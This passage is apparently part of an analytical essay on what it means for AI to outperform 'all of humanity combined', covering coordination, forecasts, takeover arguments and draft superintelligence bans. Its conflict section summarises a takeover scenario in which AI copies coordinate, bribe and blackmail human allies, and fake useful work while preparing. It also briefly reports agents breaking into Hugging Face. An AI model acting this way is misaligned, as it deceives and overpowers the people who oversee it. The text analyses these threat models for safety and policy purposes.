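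The skilled AI produces more than twice as much as any specialist working alone, but its teams lose to teams of specialists. The cooperative AI loses to every specialist one-on-one, but a million copies of it produce more than twice as much as a million people in their best teams. A test of single copies would therefore rank the skilled AI higher, even though the cooperative AI would do better against well-organised humans.

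Imas and colleagues call an AI "supercompetent" if it beats every human at every task, and "supercooperative" if its output per copy keeps growing with team size. To count as superintelligence in their sense, an AI must be both and must also coordinate better than any human. Their "minimal AGI" is at least as good as the average human in competence and coordination but is neither supercompetent nor supercooperative, and it can lose to organised humans.

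The formula is an assumption, which its authors admit is a little ad hoc, so the numbers don't predict anything about real teams. The evidence they cite suggests that current AI is well short of supercooperative. In early experiments, a team's output grew in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents would produce only three to five times as much. This measure probably understates the value of AI teams, because it doesn't count the benefit of finishing sooner.

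AI copies could eventually coordinate much better than people, because they can pass on their entire working state instead of a summary and have no careers of their own. But identical copies have the same weaknesses, so they miss the gains that a coder and a writer get from combining different skills.

### Should both sides get the same coordination?

If the humans in a comparison are ideally coordinated, it may seem fair to assume the same of the AI's copies. Otherwise, a real AI with clumsy software for dividing up work competes against an imaginary human team that never wastes effort. A comparison can also unfairly favor the AI, such as when it gets 32 attempts and an answer key to pick out the right one, while a person has to hand in a single answer.

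But there are good reasons to treat the two sides differently. How well an AI's copies cooperate is one of its abilities, so assuming perfect cooperation would hide the difference between systems whose copies work together well and those whose copies don't. Ideal coordination is even harder to define for AIs than for people, because AIs don't have the limits of human speech and memory. With unlimited time, the copies could also design a better AI and hand it the task, which Genewein and colleagues had to rule out for humans.

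It also matters which side is assumed to perform ideally. If an AI as it actually runs beats the best that humans could hypothetically do, it also beats humans as they are. But if an ideally coordinated AI beats humans as they are, the real AI might not.

It seems better to test the AI as it actually runs and change only the assumptions about the humans. The separate-attempts reading is an exception, because coverage scores mean little unless both sides get the same number of attempts or the same budget. For the other readings, a tester could run the AI once as a single agent and once as a team, using the same total compute, and publish both scores. Readers could then see how much of the result came from the AI's coordination, which they usually can't see for the humans.

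## Which reading suits forecasts, safety arguments and rules?

A tester who wants to rank two AI systems can use any reading, as long as it is the same for both. Forecasters, safety researchers and legislators have to choose more carefully, because a bet, a warning or a prison sentence may depend on whether an AI has met the benchmark. They can judge each reading by four criteria.

| Test | Separate attempts | As organised | Ideal coordination |
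|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the result? | Yes, for a recruited group | Yes, for past results; hardly for an emergency | Only a minimum |
| Does the bar stay put over time? | Yes, if the number of people is fixed | No | Mostly, though it rises with knowledge and population |
| Does it track ability rather than attention? | Yes, if people are paid to try | No | Yes |
| Which decision does it match? | Whether to use many people or an AI for separable work | How to prepare for what AI will change soon | Whether to count on better-organised people catching up |

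Separate attempts are the easiest to run as an experiment. At TasteVal's average of $9,123 per expert attempt, ten attempts at each of 50 problems would cost about $4.6 million. Because the organisers pay people to try every problem, a low score can't be due to experts being busy elsewhere. But this reading leaves out cooperation, which is most of what makes people productive. An AI that designs a better airliner than any person working alone would beat humanity on this reading, even though companies and governments compete with groups of people who cooperate.

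The as-organised reading describes the world an AI will enter, and journals, patents and company accounts already contain much of the evidence. Its weakness is that an AI's rank can change even when the AI doesn't. The imaginary vaccine AI, for example, was ahead of humanity in 2019 and behind it in 2020. A definition can prevent this by naming a year, such as "humanity as organised in 2019". The benchmark then stays fixed, but it becomes less useful for predicting what will happen in 2027.

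The ideal-coordination reading counts everything people could gain by working together, so they can't raise the bar by organising themselves better. Nobody can observe that bar, so evidence can show that an AI is below it but rarely that the AI is above it. Suppose an AI scores 60 for a design and a team of engineers scores 70. The ideal bar is then at least 70, so the AI hasn't passed it. If the AI scores 80 instead, it may have passed the bar, or a better-run team might have scored 85.

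### Forecasts

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question by casens (2021), *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, about the wait between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025 the forecasters' combined estimate was 32.6 months, down from 42.2 in late 2024. A similar question, Barnett's *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, is about a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions. Its estimate in late 2024 was 19.7 months, but the middle half of the forecast ran from 4.5 to 119 months.

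The choice of reading could account for much of a range like that. If an AI's output doubles every *d* months and one bar is *r* times as high as another, the AI reaches the higher bar

*d* × log₂ *r*

months after the lower one. Suppose output doubles every seven months, as the world's AI computing capacity recently has. A bar 4.5 times as high then takes 15 months longer to reach. A bar 25 times as high takes about 33 months longer, which is as long as the whole wait that the Metaculus forecasters expected between weak AGI and superintelligence. The delay would be much shorter for work such as chess, where the bars lie close together.

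Some questions have already resolved under one reading but might never resolve under another. One example is "When will AI solve more of the most-discussed open mathematics problems than humanity does?" Under the as-organised reading, the answer is 2026, when AI, often with human help, resolved far more of the top 300 problems than people working alone. A strict forecaster might first want to exclude the cases where people helped. Under the separate-attempts reading, somebody would have to recruit mathematicians and run the experiment. Under the ideal-coordination reading, two forecasters could agree on every fact and still disagree about what perfectly organised mathematicians would have solved.

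A market on the prediction site Manifold, *Will six months or fewer elapse between when Manifold declares the achievement*, depends on polls that deliberately define neither term, except to add that the AI needn't be able to act in the physical world. Manifold declares superintelligence achieved when more respondents answer yes than no, so traders are partly forecasting who will vote. Suppose 30 of 100 voters compare AI with the best expert, 30 with humanity as organised and 40 with an ideally coordinated humanity. A majority will vote yes once the AI passes the two lower standards. If 25 of the voters with the highest standard don't vote and 25 more with the lowest standard replace them, a majority will vote yes as soon as the AI passes the best expert.

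A vague forecast is also hard to bet on. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI forecasts, quotes two predictions that Musk made in April 2024. Musk expected AI "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, and the "total amount of sort of sentient compute" in AI to exceed that of all humans in five years. Marcus offered to bet against the first prediction, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus apparently found the second too puzzling to bet on. Fortune (2024) reported the second prediction as AI becoming "smarter than every human on earth", which turns a total into a comparison with each person. Musk had already predicted that AI would be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025.

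The as-organised reading, with a fixed year and a published list of tasks, probably suits forecasters best. It measures how much attention people give the tasks as well as how able they are, but both sides of a bet can at least find out who won.

### Conflict between AI and humans

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He thinks AIs could do this without being smarter than people, because there could be so many of them.

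Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year, which is equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, until there were billions of them.

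He asks readers to assume that the AIs "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He also uses this assumption to answer people who expect rival companies' AIs to keep each other in check. If the AIs side with one another, he argues, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

Comparing totals makes sense only if people also act together, but Karnofsky's AIs win partly because people don't. The AIs recruit human allies with promises, bribes and blackmail, and pretend to do useful work on company servers while they prepare. Once they have a base of their own, they gain enough weapons and human allies there that people hesitate to attack it, and the full scale of the threat may still look ambiguous. An ideally coordinated humanity would supply no willing allies and could agree to switch off the suspect data centres, though deception might still work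 against it. The argument therefore sets almost perfectly coordinated AIs against humanity as organised now. That suits a warning, because this is the humanity AIs would face, but it gives less support to the claim that AIs would beat "all of us combined" in the ideal sense.

The comparison also depends heavily on how well we assume the AIs coordinate. If output grew with team size as slowly as in the early experiments that Imas and colleagues cite, 300 million copies would produce only as much as 12,000 to 600,000 copies that lost nothing to coordination, though nobody has tested teams nearly that large. Small teams on separate jobs would lose less. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had organised themselves without anyone asking them to.

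People who debated the term "overwhelming superintelligence" online reached a similar view of the human side of the comparison. One suggested comparing all machine intelligence with all human intelligence, then narrowed the human total to the part that people can effectively coordinate. Another pointed out that an AI could win without being as smart as humanity as a whole if humanity mustered only a fraction of its power.

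In symbols, let *I* be humanity's strength under ideal coordination, *f* the fraction that people actually bring to bear and *A* the strength of the AI. The AI wins if

*A* > *f* × *I*

If *I* is 100 and *A* is 30, the same AI wins when people muster 20% of their strength and loses when they muster 40%.

One participant in the same debate objected that whether an AI overwhelms people depends on their precautions as well as on its intelligence. A measure of intelligence should therefore hold *f* fixed. Another participant argued that someone who wants to survive may prefer to leave *f* in, because it shows that people can avoid losing either by not building an AI that strong or by making civilisation harder to defeat.

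A company that wants to show its AI can't take over should assume that the copies cooperate well and that people respond no better than they do now. This differs from the advice to test an AI as it actually runs, because a safety argument has to cover what the copies might do later. The ideal-coordination bar would make a very poor alarm, because in the example it would go off at 100, although the AI could already win at 30. The bar suits the much stronger claim that no human response, however well organised, could stop an AI.

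### Replacing workers

An AI can replace workers without beating humanity, or even the best expert. Suppose again that a million translators each produce eight pages a day. An AI that translates better than anyone alive but manages only 200 pages a day can replace 25 translators. One that is only as good as an ordinary translator could take over the whole market if it can produce eight million pages a day at a lower price.

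Total output and price therefore matter most for economic replacement. The relevant human total is the as-organised one, not what people could produce if they cooperated ideally, because employers choose between AI and the workers they can actually hire. But total output alone doesn't determine how many people lose their jobs. If cheap translation raised demand to 20 million pages a day and AI could supply only eight million, people would have the other 12 million to translate, which is more than before.

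Karnofsky imagines a "virtual economy" of AIs at least as big as the human one. Metaculus sets a lower bar by asking when world output will first be 25% higher than in every previous year, so a recovery from a recession wouldn't count. If people kept producing what they had before, AI would need to add output equal to only a quarter of the human economy. The question doesn't require a definition of superintelligence, but it can't separate what AIs produce from what people produce with AI's help.

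### What a prohibition would cover

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement's preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the phrase "all humans at most cognitive tasks". A news report, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025), describes AI that could exceed "the intelligence of all of humanity".

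"All humans" probably means each human here. In the press release, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that AI could soon surpass "most individuals", which makes a single person the natural comparison. Suppose an AI beats the best expert on 97 of 100 tasks and humanity's joint effort on 55. It is superintelligent by the preamble's standard of "essentially all" tasks only if "all humans" means each human, rather than all humans working together, but it meets the press release's standard of "most" tasks under either reading.

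A ban based on humanity's joint performance would start later and would be easy to evade. A company could legally train an AI better than every living person at every task, as long as one copy couldn't match everyone's combined work. The company could then run ten million copies and exceed humanity's joint performance without further development. Such a law would have to regulate the number of copies as well as the model.

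Four drafts from 2025 and 2026 attempt a legal definition. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the nonprofit ControlAI drafted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains the fourth, a draft treaty.

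| Draft | Whom the AI must match or beat | What sets off restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | "Human" performance across most domains or tasks; the AI must also be autonomous and potentially able to change itself to escape control | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Sanders and Casar | "Human" performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or humanity in a struggle for power | Meeting the definition, or showing dangerous "precursor" traits |
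| ControlAI | Britain's armed forces, government, intelligence services and police | Work towards such a system, including on "precursor" skills |
| Scher and colleagues | "Humans" at all cognitive tasks | Training with more than 10²² operations; a ban above 10²⁴ |

Leaving "human" undefined does little harm in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would make developers submit their largest models for testing but wouldn't ban superintelligence. It matters far more in Sanders and Casar's proposal, which would ban it, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. If "human" means a typical person, some AIs already on sale may qualify as superintelligence, since current models beat most people at the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and many other tasks. The ban would start later if "human" means the best expert in each field, and later still if it means everyone together. American courts sometimes read unclear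 criminal laws in the defendant's favour, which would raise the threshold.

The sources also differ on whether the ban would cover AI that only matches human performance. The sponsors' summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" it, while Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) both describe a ban on AI that exceeds it. The difference may not matter much, because Roll Call also reports that the ban would extend to AI with precursor traits, such as the ability to deceive humans, and existing models can do that.

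ControlAI's draft drops the comparison of intelligence and uses the as-organised reading with named opponents. An AI counts as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security by evading, subverting or disabling the relevant authorities. This matches the danger well, but the threshold changes with the authorities' capabilities. An illegal system could become legal if the police got better computers, and a legal one could become illegal if the cyber-defence budget were cut. The draft also doesn't specify whether the AI must be able to defeat one of the four authorities or all of them, so it has the same "each" or "together" problem.

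In practice, the offences would apply much earlier. A developer would commit an offence by deliberately working to improve an AI's skill at cyberattacks, manipulation, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology, or by automating AI research. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment.

Scher and colleagues rely on their definition least, because their treaty would ban using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, whatever the model could do. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much. The treaty would also require anyone with more than 16 H100 chips to keep them in monitored facilities. Even at full speed, 16 of these chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

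Inspectors can count chips before a dangerous AI exists, but they can't compare an AI with humanity until it is finished. A compute limit also bans many harmless models. It weakens over time because better methods produce more capable AI from the same amount of computing, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research too. Still, a limit on inputs or on specific dangerous abilities seems a much better trigger than any version of "smarter than humanity", though legislators can use that phrase to explain what a law is meant to prevent.

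None of these drafts is close to becoming law. Cappelletti considers the Sanders and Casar bill unlikely to pass Congress. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the British government won't support Sobel's bill. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet.

### A model definition

The following definition uses the ideal-coordination reading. An AI outperforms all of humanity combined if it wins at least 95 of 100 tasks under these conditions:

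| Assumption | Setting |
|---|---|
| Tasks | A list published in advance of 100 projects that each end in a document or computer file, with 20 each of volume work, searches, single lines of thought, designs with many parts and problems with scattered clues |
| Who takes part | Any group of people alive on 1 January 2026, from one person to everyone; the rest stay out of the way |
| Who does what | The best division of work the group could find, starting from present institutions and with no plan made beforehand |
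| What they tell each other | Everything useful, at the speed at which people speak, listen and read |
| What they want | The highest score on the task |
| Human time | One year per task, as if it were the only one |
| Human tools | Publications and equipment available on 1 January 2026, but no general-purpose AI, and no building one |
| The AI's conditions | One fixed version, run as it actually runs, in any number of copies; one year and $1 billion of computing per task at 2026 prices; the same publications and equipment; no human help |
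| Who picks the result | Each side submits one answer without seeing the marking key |
| Scoring | Judges who don't know which side produced an answer mark both by the same rules; the average expected score counts |
| Evidence | A panel publishes a range for the best score humans could reach, and the AI must beat the top of it; a real group that reliably beats the AI under these conditions wins the task for humanity |

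The numbers are arbitrary, and the list leaves out collective action, such as stopping an epidemic, because the AI would need people to obey it. For a forecast, "people work as they did in 2025, with $1 billion per task" could replace the four rows on who takes part, who does what, what they tell each other and what they want. The panel could then use records instead of guesses. For the separate-attempts reading, "a thousand paid experts work alone" could replace those rows. The AI would also get a thousand attempts, and the same method would be used to choose each side's best answer. A safety argument needs different tasks, such as keeping control of a data centre, and should assume that the AI's copies coordinate as well as they plausibly could while people respond as they do now.
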